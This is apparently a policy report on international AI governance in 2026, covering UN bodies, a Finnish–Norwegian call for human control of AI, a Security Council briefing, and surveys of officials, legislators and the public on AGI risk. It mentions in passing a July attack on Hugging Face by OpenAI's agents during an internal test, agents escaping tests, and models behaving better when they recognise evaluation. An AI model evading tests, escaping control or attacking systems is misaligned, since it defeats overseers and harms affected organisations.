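One reason to start with limited steps is that international institutions take years to build. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an atomic energy agency at the United Nations in 1953. The agency opened in 1957, but it began checking compliance with the Non-Proliferation Treaty only after 1970. AI bodies have also been slow to form. UN members promised a scientific panel on AI in September 2024, created it in August 2025 and approved its members in February 2026. Its first brief appeared that September, two years after the promise. If governments wait for proof that AGI is close before they start, they might not have that much time left.

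Companies released several generations of AI models while the UN was setting up its panel, which is a reason not to rely on such bodies. The columnist in The Indian Express who compared AI with cyberattacks wants the UN's AI bodies to have mandates "measured in months rather than sessions".

Advocates also argue that the same tools would be useful in very different futures. A test of a model's ability to break into a power company's computers matters whether AGI arrives in 2028 or never. If governments later decided to limit training, they would need testers to find out what models could do and incident reports to learn when a limit had failed.

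In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI research, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a planned response to a panicked one and signed the request.

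Less evidence supports the hope that small agreements will build trust. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in June 1963, signed a partial ban on nuclear tests that August, and agreed to limit missiles in 1972. But the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments in 1962, and that fear could explain the first two agreements without any growth in trust. In cybersecurity, years of talks have not made voluntary norms binding. The other two reasons for limited steps would still hold if trust never grew.

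### Shared science and common tests

The most developed of these steps is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley Park. Its first full edition came out in January 2025. The report summarises research and does not recommend policies, so governments that want different policies can all support it. It describes disagreement among experts about loss of control, which some thought implausible, some thought likely, and others thought modestly likely but severe enough to deserve attention.

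The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may adopt measures that prove unnecessary or ineffective, while one that waits for strong evidence may be unprepared. Limited steps are one response, because they sacrifice less than a ban would if the fears prove groundless, and they also produce some of the missing evidence.

The second edition, in February 2026, reported that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use. That weakens the case for relying on tests before release, since a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in real use. TIME reported that the American government, which backed the first edition, did not back the second.

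The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a broader mandate from governments. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved its 40 members by 117 votes to two, according to Shorouk News' *الموافقة على لجنة أممية لبحث تأثير الذكاء الاصطناعي رغم اعتراض أمريكا*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, while China, Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said the panel would let every country take part on an equal footing, whatever its technical capacity. This partly answers the complaint that rich countries set the agenda.

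The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and objected to how the UN had chosen its members. She said the United States would not give authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. The panel can only issue reports and has no such authority. But a scientific assessment can prepare the way for rules, as the UN's climate reports did, so a government that opposes global rules has some reason to oppose the assessment too.

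The panel published its first thematic brief, on AI safety and the risk of losing human control, on 21 September 2026. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) reports that the brief covered the July attack on Hugging Face. The UN thus produced an official account of a major incident within about ten weeks, much less time than it took to set up the panel.

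The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in the same resolution as the panel. The Dialogue is open to all member states and first met in Geneva in July 2026. The Assembly designed the meeting to end with a non-binding summary by its co-chairs. The panel, a small body of experts, would supply evidence for all states to discuss in the Dialogue, an arrangement the UN had already used for cybersecurity.

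A group of national institutes does more technical work. At the Seoul summit in 2024, ministers said these institutes would share good practice and test data, and develop compatible guidelines for safety tests, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, first met in San Francisco that November, but China did not join the group.

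The members have run joint tests, though none has to block a model that does badly. In the first, American, British and Singaporean testers examined the same Meta model and found that small differences in method could change the results. A later exercise, published in July 2025, tested in several languages whether AI agents would leak private information, assist fraud or carry out cyberattacks. Its main purpose was to improve the tests. Common standards require such work, because two governments cannot enforce the same limit if their testers get different scores from the same model.

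In December 2025 the group dropped "safety institutes" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The American institute had dropped "safety" from its name six months earlier. The United States stayed in the network, which suggests that it will cooperate more readily on measurement than on rules.

### What experts asked the UN to do about AGI

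Most of these bodies deal with AI in general, but in May 2025 a group of experts asked the UN to act on AGI specifically. They wrote for the Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, an association of the Assembly's former presidents that can advise the UN but has no power over it. Jerome Glenn, who studies long-term trends, led the group, and its members included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University in Beijing.

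The experts thought AGI might arrive within the decade. They asked the General Assembly to hold a special session on it and consider four measures:

- an observatory to follow progress towards AGI and give early warning
- an international system to certify that AGI is secure and trustworthy
- a UN framework convention on AGI
- a study of whether the UN should have an AGI agency

Three months later the Assembly created the scientific panel, which can do some of the work of the proposed observatory. The experts deserve little credit for the panel, since governments had promised it in 2024. The Assembly has not held the special session, adopted a convention or created an agency. One explanation is that governments could support a panel on AI without accepting that AGI was a serious possibility, but would have had to accept this to support the plan.

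### The Finnish–Norwegian call

The leaders who signed the call of 21 September 2026 revived the idea of an institution without mentioning AGI. The full text, published by the office of the President of Finland, says that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control".

The leaders wanted mandatory tests, common standards, shared incident reports and possibly a new institution. They also wanted companies to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks, and asked governments to make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted testing.

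The signatories were unusually varied. Finland and Norway brought in nine other European countries: Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands and Spain. The rest of the 20 were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, as did Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission, which explains why some reporters counted 22 countries. By the next day, 21 countries and the Commission had signed, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

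Signing committed these governments to very little. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the call is not binding, creates no agency or global testing system, and does not specify the thresholds at which states would meet. The leaders warned against widening the gap in access to AI, a concern of many poorer countries, but promised no money. According to Finance.ua's *20 країн вимагають створити глобальний регулятор штучного інтелекту*, Nicolas Moës, head of the non-profit The Future Society, said governments would have to back their words with diplomatic, political and financial capital.

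The vagueness was partly deliberate. Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, left the form of the institution open so that governments would not reject it just because the UN was involved, according to enikos.gr's *AI*. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, hoped the G7 and the G20 would take up the work because they are smaller and more focused, DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman* reported. The United States, which belongs to both groups, did not sign, and neither did China or India, which belong to the G20. Støre also went slightly beyond the text by saying that the most advanced models should develop only as fast as people can keep control of them.

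### The Security Council hears the company heads

On 23 September, two days after the call, the Security Council heard from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. The Council had discussed AI in each of the previous three years, but this was its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control.

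Amodei asked for "narrow" agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). He also wanted better ways to evaluate models and common standards for testing them. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) adds that he asked for an international system for reporting serious incidents. Almost every state has already renounced biological weapons by treaty, so a ban on using AI to make them would be easy to accept but would do little to show whether states would accept a limit that required them to give something up.

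Altman argued that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone. Delangue, whose company had been attacked by OpenAI's agents, also wanted better disclosure of incidents, but he warned against "fear-based narratives". He thought the greatest danger was that only a few companies and countries would have powerful AI.

Bengio, the UN panel's co-chair, went further than Amodei and called for governments to license frontier AI, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Tech chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* (Yeni Şafak) reported that he also told the Council "the race is not a law of nature" but the result of choices, many of them made by the companies. If he is right, a company head who asks governments to solve the problem could also slow down without them.

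Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said the heads of AI companies were telling governments that "it cannot be left to them to prevent disaster" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be*). France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age and called for international regulation.

Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, rejected a global regulatory scheme. "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," he said, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, and he urged governments to share good practice and build their own expertise. His principle supports at least the limited step of testing, since governments can hardly understand the technology without it. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, favoured closer cooperation on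 regulation and emergencies. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reported that he also accused unnamed major powers of trying to preserve their lead through monopoly.

The UN meeting produced no agreement and no common limit on the pace of AI development, according to RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*. The Security Council is the only UN body that can impose binding duties on every member state. But the United States and China can each veto its resolutions, so it is unlikely to impose duties on AI development that either opposes.

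### A divided vote in November

Two months later, governments split over a resolution that nominally supported the bodies most of them had backed in February. Russia drafted the resolution, whose title endorsed the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, and Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-sponsored it. The General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic development, approved it by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing the UN, reports 47 abstentions, while Russian outlets report 42.

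China, India and Brazil voted for a Russian draft resolution on AI in a UN General Assembly committee, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). The United States and the European Union objected. The draft opposed the monopolisation of AI by a few companies and countries, called for wider access for developing countries and excluded military uses, according to Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026). A Russian diplomat told Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, that Western governments objected mainly to the passages on sharing technology and helping poorer countries develop. Those governments may also have been unwilling to support a Russian initiative. The full Assembly was due to consider the text in December.

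The vote casts some doubt on the argument that small agreements lead to larger ones. Governments that had agreed to study AI together were soon divided over who should benefit from it. Talks on human control of weapons also stalled. In September, ministers and UN officials called for negotiations on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons to begin in November, but that month the UN postponed its discussion of them until 2028, 72news.ru reported.

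### Whether the steps are too weak

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the leaders' speeches but wanted governments to do much more. In *Statement* (2026), he asked every country to license AI companies, make their executives criminally liable for serious harm, and exclude companies that fail basic safety requirements. He also wanted a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. In *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect also urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement.

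The Hugging Face attack supports the critics. Because it began during an internal test, a rule requiring tests before release would not have stopped it. Governments would have needed rules about how companies train and test models internally, which the Finnish–Norwegian call barely addresses.

Defenders of limited steps can reply that the stronger measures depend on the weaker ones. A licensing office needs reliable tests, and a court needs a record of incidents before it can decide whether an executive was negligent. Some limited steps could also become compulsory. The Indian Express columnist would leave much of the system voluntary but make a few duties binding from the start. Koh and Walton (2026) also argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that the company heads' warnings make work on international law urgent.

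These replies show that limited steps are useful preparation, but not that governments will go further. A minister can cite a panel or a dialogue as a reason to do nothing else. Campaigners for "red lines", meaning AI uses and behaviours that states would forbid, tried to prevent this by setting a deadline. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people asked governments to agree on such limits by the end of 2026, according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025). The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* now lists more than 300 prominent supporters, including 11 former heads of state and ministers. By late November 2026 states had not adopted such an agreement.

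### The missing states

The other main criticism is that countries outside the agreement build most of the models that worry those inside it. Companies in the United States and China could ignore every standard in the Finnish–Norwegian call, and Mesazhi reported that both governments had rejected calls to slow development for the sake of safety. India's absence also matters, because its support would have brought in a very large market and an influential voice among developing countries.

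Stubb answers that a large group can create momentum, and that guardrails are in the interest of both Washington and Beijing. The signatories also have some power of their own because Germany, Canada, Australia and the Gulf states are valuable markets. Together they could make independent testing a condition of selling AI there. A company might then test a model once to the common standard and sell the same version everywhere. But it might withhold its best models, and few signatories have a domestic replacement.

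Cooperation can also continue on issues where the absent states are willing to take part. The United States and China have agreed on a channel for reporting incidents to each other. In June 2026 the G7, which includes the United States, pledged closer coordination on advanced AI and asked experts to assess its effects on financial stability and jobs. The leaders also discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, according to News Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). Five days earlier, the Commerce Department had restricted foreign access to Anthropic's newest models. Such a scheme would suit Washington, which could cooperate with allies while still deciding who received the technology.

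Other agreements without the great powers have a mixed record. The United States, China and Russia stayed out of the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, but more than 160 countries joined, and some countries outside it also stopped exporting mines. However, Finland, Estonia and Latvia, which all signed the AI call, have recently left the landmine treaty because they feared an attack by Russia, which had kept the weapon they gave up. The AI call requires no comparable sacrifice, so its signatories have little reason to abandon it, but binding limits on their own AI development could put them in a similar position.

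## What legislators and officials say they believe

A country's vote at the United Nations is poor evidence of what its individual officials and legislators think about AGI. An official who fears AGI may still have to defend a policy that ignores it. Legislators have more freedom, but they still have to consider voters and party leaders. Opinions given in confidence are a better guide to belief than public statements or votes, because people face no consequences for them. The lack of consequences also makes these opinions a poor guide to what people will do.

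### Confidential answers from American security officials

In September 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, published *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), which reports a confidential survey of 111 people who work on national security. They answered between 30 April and 15 July. Of these, 87 percent worked or had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years. They included retired generals and former senior staff of the National Security Council. Among those with government experience, 47 percent had served in the Defense Department, 36 percent in the State Department and 17 percent in Congress, the last group mostly a handful of people who could have been either members or staff. The survey is therefore mainly evidence about the executive branch.

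The institute defined AGI as AI with "human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains". The median respondent expected it in 2032, and 80 percent expected it by 2035. The median date for superintelligence was 2038, though 20 people thought AGI would never lead to it. The institute asked for early, central and late estimates, but 17 people gave theirs in an impossible order, so these dates are rough.

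Respondents disagreed widely about how likely AI was to operate outside human control within ten years. The median estimate was 33 percent, but a quarter of respondents said 15 percent or less and another quarter said 75 percent or more. Only 26 percent saw at least a one-in-ten chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and most put the chance of human extinction within 50 years below 1 percent.

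Many respondents must therefore have had in mind a loss of control that stops well short of mass death, perhaps agents that escape a test and break into another company's computers. Their 33 percent is not an estimate of the danger that campaigners for a ban describe. The figure is also easy to exaggerate. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that one of the researchers said at the launch that respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. At least half of the respondents, however, thought this less likely than not.

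The institute also asked what risk of catastrophe society should accept for the benefits of leading in AI. The largest group, 35 percent, set the limit below 1 percent, while 12 percent would accept a risk of 20 percent or more. A further 24 percent were too uncertain to name a figure.

Only 56 of the 111 people in the sample gave a definite answer about both the risk and their own limit. Of these 56, 61 percent put the risk at or above their limit. According to one heading in the report, most experts place the risk above their limit. But the 61 percent includes people whose two answers fell in the same range (16 percent of the 56), so their estimates could have been slightly above or below their limits. The share clearly above was 45 percent, or about 25 people.

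Several respondents rejected the idea of planning around AGI, though they were not necessarily unconcerned about AI. One wrote that AGI and superintelligence were not "useful constructs to inform policy". Another argued that the armed forces could improve their abilities without deciding how likely AGI was. Some suspected companies of shaping the definition of AGI to attract investment, a complaint also common among academic critics of the term.

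Other respondents complained that their colleagues were not worried enough. One said the American security establishment "does not yet feel the AGI", and many agreed that the establishment underestimated the pace of change. If they are right, the typical security official expects AGI later than these respondents do, or hardly thinks about it.

### What the same officials want from other countries

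When the institute asked whether the United States should pursue arms control for AI-enabled weapons, 61 percent said yes, 10 percent said no and 17 percent were unsure. Most of the rest gave conditional support, and some of them doubted that anyone could enforce an arms control agreement. The question was about weapons, so a respondent could say yes without wanting any limit on AGI.

About three quarters of respondents thought that testing and evaluating models would be effective protection against catastrophe, but only 44 percent said the same of international coordination, the lowest figure for any measure on the list. Those who doubted coordination may have thought agreements would do little good, or they may not have expected rival states to reach any. Someone with the second view might support a treaty that China was willing to sign.

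They agreed most about nuclear weapons. About 96 percent wanted people to make every decision to use them, and 89 percent opposed giving AI autonomous control of nuclear command systems. These answers are consistent with the understanding Xi and Biden reached in 2024, but neither the answers nor the understanding implies a view about AGI.

The question closest to AGI was which kind of AI respondents would develop first, and only 10 percent chose systems that were both general-purpose and highly autonomous. This is a problem for advocates of a Manhattan Project for AGI, which would build such systems. Yet the group did not favour a general slowdown. Given a choice between speed and safety, 38 percent wanted a balance, 32 percent leaned towards safety and 29 percent towards speed. None of these policy questions covered a treaty on superintelligence, so the survey does not show how many security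 officials would support one.

### How far the survey can be trusted

The institute sent 350 invitations through professional networks and asked participants to suggest others, so the sample was not random. It offered $150 for the survey, which had more than 70 questions and took up to 50 minutes. People already interested in AI were probably more willing to finish a survey that long. Of the participants, 93 percent had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and all were based in the United States.

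The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, supported the project as a partner. Its head of national security work spoke at the launch and urged detailed talks with China. The think tank takes sole responsibility for the analysis, and some results, such as the low estimates of extinction risk, would do little to help a campaign. The partnership is still a reason to read the answers rather than the headlines.

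By contrast, the survey's timing may have lowered the estimates. It opened soon after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with unusual hacking skills, but closed just before the public learned of the attack on Hugging Face, so the same people might have given higher estimates in August.

The survey shows that some experienced American security officials share campaigners' and AI researchers' fear of losing control of AI. A recruited sample of 111 people is not enough to establish how common such officials are in government.

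### Local politicians before and after ChatGPT

Two earlier surveys questioned politicians with no particular connection to AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of 524 elected officials from American counties, towns and cities in spring 2022, and of 504 a year later, after the release of ChatGPT. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 percent overall, from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans, and from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats.

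They also became more pessimistic about the long run. In 2022 they were almost evenly split over whether AI's overall effects up to 2100 would be good or bad. A year later, 55 percent expected bad effects and 22 percent expected good ones. ChatGPT is the obvious explanation, though Hatz and colleagues could not rule out other causes.

Large majorities of these officials expected everyday dangers such as more surveillance and misinformation. The most popular policy was stricter data privacy, which 80 percent supported. The questions about regulation concerned American rules, so the answers measure general support for regulation but not willingness to accept international limits.

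Only 30 percent of the officials felt well enough informed to make decisions about AI, while 52 percent did not. Their opinions had moved 18 points in a year and, since most felt uninformed, could easily move again. Campaigners and industry lobbyists could both influence them by offering briefings.

### Members of Congress in public

In January 2026, an independent analyst tried to find out what every member of Congress had said about AI. The analyst used Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to search the web for each member's public statements, then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to score how seriously each member took AGI, how much they worried about a threat to humanity, and how much they focused on competition with China.

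Only about 20 of the 535 members of Congress appeared to take AGI seriously, and they came from both parties. The search found no substantial statement about AI from another 151. Most members who did discuss AI brought up China, and the most conservative were more likely to raise no other issue. The members most worried about human extinction were mainly Democrats.

About a third of those who took AGI seriously were worried mainly about losing a race to build it. Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, said that if the country fell behind China, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison". Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who was studying for a master's degree in machine learning, argued that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction was too large to ignore. A campaign that persuaded more members to take AGI seriously could therefore increase the number worried about losing a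 race as well as the number worried about extinction.

The scores are weak evidence. A model can only score the quotations it finds, and a member who sits on a technology committee has far more of them than one who works on farming. Politicians also choose their words for an audience, so a score measures what they were willing to say. The analyst checked the published quotations and some of the scores and found them reasonable, but warned that the scores were noisy. Nobody had trained people to score the same statements independently, which is the usual way to test a scoring method.

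Some of the individual results look doubtful. The list of members who took AGI seriously included Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, because he had said that AI might be among the most consequential technologies of the century, but someone who thought AGI was impossible could say the same. Dan Crenshaw of Texas was included largely because he had recorded a podcast in 2023 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on extinction risk.

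The study also went out of date quickly. In April 2026 a House subcommittee invited academics and company executives to discuss AI and American power. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction", according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026). Burlison praised one company's automated factories as the closest thing to Star Trek he had seen, and asked how districts could attract AI firms.

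Yassamin Ansari, who also attended, raised AI's use in the war with Iran, its energy demand and its effect on the climate. Five months later she was an original backer of the Sanders–Casar bill to ban superintelligence. Either she changed her mind during a summer of incidents, or she already held that view and talked about something else that day. In either case, a model scoring her April remarks would have missed her later support for a ban.

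Members of both parties introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July. Sponsoring a bill is better evidence of a member's beliefs than a quotation, because it ties the member to a particular text. But a member can sponsor a bill for the emergency shutdown of domestic AI systems and still oppose any treaty.

Strong language can be hard to interpret. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti welcomed Vice-President JD Vance's advice to AI companies: "if you're building Frankenstein, stop". A model would probably score that as deep concern, although Vance was addressing companies and his administration continued to reject international control.

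### ControlAI's meetings with British politicians

Miotti's campaign group, ControlAI, began briefing British politicians in autumn 2024, with no contacts in Parliament. García Martínez, who led the briefings, reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that the group had held 140 introductory meetings by February 2026. Politicians attended 126 of these in person and sent only staff to the other 14. About 42 percent of the meetings were with MPs, 35 percent with members of the House of Lords, and most of the rest with members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

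ControlAI asked each politician to sign a statement. By 5 May 2026, 125 had signed, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the other legislatures, according to lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*. Nearly half of the politicians who met ControlAI without already supporting it went on to sign. lgonza and the co-authors belong to a group that works with ControlAI and let ControlAI comment on a draft, which they disclose as a potential conflict of interest.

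The figure of nearly one in two can't be assumed to hold for all of Parliament, because the politicians who accepted ControlAI's invitation to meet were probably more curious or more worried than those who ignored it. lgonza also gives the signatories as 8.9 percent of all parliamentarians. That implies a total of about 1,400, roughly the size of Westminster's two chambers, so the calculation seems to include the 32 signatories from elsewhere but not their colleagues. The 93 signatories at Westminster would be between 6 and 7 percent of its members.

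Politicians' decisions to sign depended partly on who had already signed. García Martínez recalls that the first ten supporters were the hardest to win. After 40 or 50, existing supporters introduced their colleagues, and politicians found it easier to join people they trusted. Most political campaigns grow this way, but it makes later signatures weaker evidence of conviction than early ones.

The statement notes that leading scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and it asserts that superintelligence "would compromise national and global security". But its only request is that Britain introduce the binding regulation the country had already promised for the most powerful AI, so a politician could sign the statement and still oppose a ban. ControlAI raised the case for a ban more directly as its relationships with politicians developed.

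Fewer politicians supported stronger measures:

| What they put their names to | Supporters | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| ControlAI's campaign statement, by May 2026 | 93 at Westminster and 32 in other legislatures | Binding British rules for the most powerful AI |
| Amendment to a cybersecurity bill, March 2026 | 11 MPs as co-sponsors | A power for ministers to order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency |
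| Letter to the prime minister, September 2026 | More than 70 MPs and peers | Government support for a bill to ban superintelligence |

The letter is the best evidence of support for a ban. About one in 20 members at Westminster signed it, which is far from a majority but a lot for a proposal that hardly any British politician had heard of two years earlier. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported that the government did not consider a ban the right approach.

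Supporters do not all want the same thing. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who leads the campaign in the Lords, wants the government to recognise superintelligence formally as a security threat. She considers global regulation difficult but urgent. She also wants heavy investment in British AI, and told Ahmed that the country needed "even a tiny stake" in the technology's development (*Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, 2026). A count of signatures does not distinguish fear of superintelligence from a wish for national capacity.

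From late 2024 to the end of 2025, ministers had at least 530 AI-related meetings with the industry or its supporters and about one with ControlAI, according to records found by lgonza. Such meetings are a normal part of a minister's job and do not prove undue influence, but they are a good reason not to infer ministers' views from those of backbenchers whom ControlAI briefed.

Some evidence supports ControlAI's side. When it first showed the statement to MPs and their staff, they predicted that no politician would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but more than 100 did. García Martínez also found that many were surprised to learn that engineers do not program AI systems to deceive people or resist being shut down. Like the American local officials, they had known little about the subject, and some were willing to take a public position after hearing one side of it.

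### Briefings in North America

ControlAI advertises more than 100 briefings for members of Congress and their staff, but by May 2026 it had briefed only 18 members in person, or about 3 percent of Congress. The rest of its audience were staff, at more than 90 offices. Staff can influence how a member votes, but attending a briefing does not commit anyone to a position. Miotti has since shared a draft ban with congressional offices of both parties, but this does not show that any of them support it.

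ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries by March 2026, according to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026). That total includes lawmakers who declined to support the campaign after being briefed.

Canadian supporters have signed a much stronger statement than the British one. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for Canada asks the government to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligence, which amounts to a ban with inspection. One MP, Martin Champoux, signed for all the MPs in his party, the Bloc Québécois, so his signature could count as one supporter or as about 20. The party may sincerely hold this position, but his signature is not evidence that each of his colleagues has studied the question.

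### Why a vote would be a harder test

Politicians can sign a statement that goes further than they believe, or stay silent about a risk that worries them. Some of the MPs who expected nobody to sign a statement about extinction may have feared it themselves but worried about looking foolish. When legislators vote, they have to choose, and they usually have to weigh that fear against party loyalty, jobs and competition with China.

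Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill in the British Parliament in September 2026 to ban superintelligent AI, which ControlAI had drafted, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The ban would cover AI able to seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Ministers would also monitor and restrict the resources needed to build it.

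Parliament scheduled the bill's main debate for 13 November. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* described this one as unlikely to get much further without government support. In the Lords, the Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones had proposed a "kill switch" as a last resort against a runaway system, TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reported, but the government had rejected the idea.

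Most members of the US Congress had not yet had to take a position on the Sanders–Casar bill. Maxwell Frost, the senior Democrat at the April discussion, wanted "common sense guardrails" but said he had no faith in Congress to put them in place in time.

Even a vote for a ban would not fully show an MP's position on international coordination. Sobel's bill would have Britain lead a coalition to prohibit superintelligence worldwide, but an MP could vote for it and later reject a treaty that let foreign inspectors into British data centres.

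## What the public thinks about the danger and about slowing down

Legislators voting on a ban could get very different ideas of public opinion depending on which poll they read. Within a few weeks in autumn 2026, three national polls asked Americans whether AI endangers humanity. In the first, 73 percent were concerned that it might. In the second, 62 percent thought it could, and in the third, 33 percent saw a high risk.

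### How three different figures can all be right

The highest figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 73 percent of respondents were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. That total includes 38 percent who were very concerned and 35 percent who were somewhat concerned. Another 14 percent were not so concerned, and 11 percent were not concerned at all. The pollsters questioned 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, according to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*.

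In October, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 62 percent of voters thought AI could get out of control and put humanity's future at risk. Respondents could think such a disaster was possible without worrying much about it.

From 9 to 13 October, ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos asked 2,545 adults to rate several possible consequences of the growth of AI. Thirty-three percent saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Many more saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems (73 percent) or eliminate many jobs (65 percent).

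Suppose a woman thinks there is a 5 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity. She would probably tell Quinnipiac that she was somewhat concerned, and she would agree with the Reuters/Ipsos statement that it could happen. But she may well not call 5 percent a high risk, especially just after considering hacking and job losses. The same opinion would then put her in the 73 percent and the 62 percent but not the 33 percent.

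If people like her explain the gap, the strongest answers in each poll should be closer together, and they are. In September, 38 percent were very concerned, and in October, 33 percent saw a high risk. A poll that Public First, a London research firm, carried out for Politico fits the same pattern. It questioned 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17 percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent saw a moderate one. A reporter could accurately say that 17, 37 or 63 percent of Americans were worried, depending on which answers the reporter counted as worry.

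These polls suggest that about a third of Americans take the danger very seriously and roughly another third think it possible or worry about it a little. Democrats are more worried than Republicans. In the ABC poll, 40 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction.

Many of these people may be thinking of humans misusing AI rather than AI escaping human control. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own. Still, most Americans also worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).

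### How a question can shape the answer

Asking people how concerned they are that AI will end humanity implies that it might. In 2023, YouGov tried to remove this implication. It first asked how likely AI was to end the human race, let people answer that this was impossible, and asked about concern only those who did not say so. It also listed AI with eight other possible causes of extinction, so that respondents would not consider it alone. In an earlier poll, YouGov had first asked about a pause in AI development, which might have put people in a more negative mood.

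People may also agree with almost any prediction that sounds plausible. In October 2025 YouGov asked 1,770 adults for Yahoo how likely they thought various futures were. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* reported that most respondents expected AI to destroy humanity eventually, and that 61 percent thought it would probably never surpass human intelligence. At least one respondent in ten must therefore have agreed with both. The two answers are compatible, but some of these people had probably not thought much about either.

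A different survey got a much lower figure the following summer. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27 percent of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. The difference probably comes from the wording and the sample, since fear is unlikely to have halved in eight months while AI became more capable. The earlier question's "one day" sets no time limit, and "destroy humanity" could mean something less final than extinction.

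### Slowing, pausing and banning

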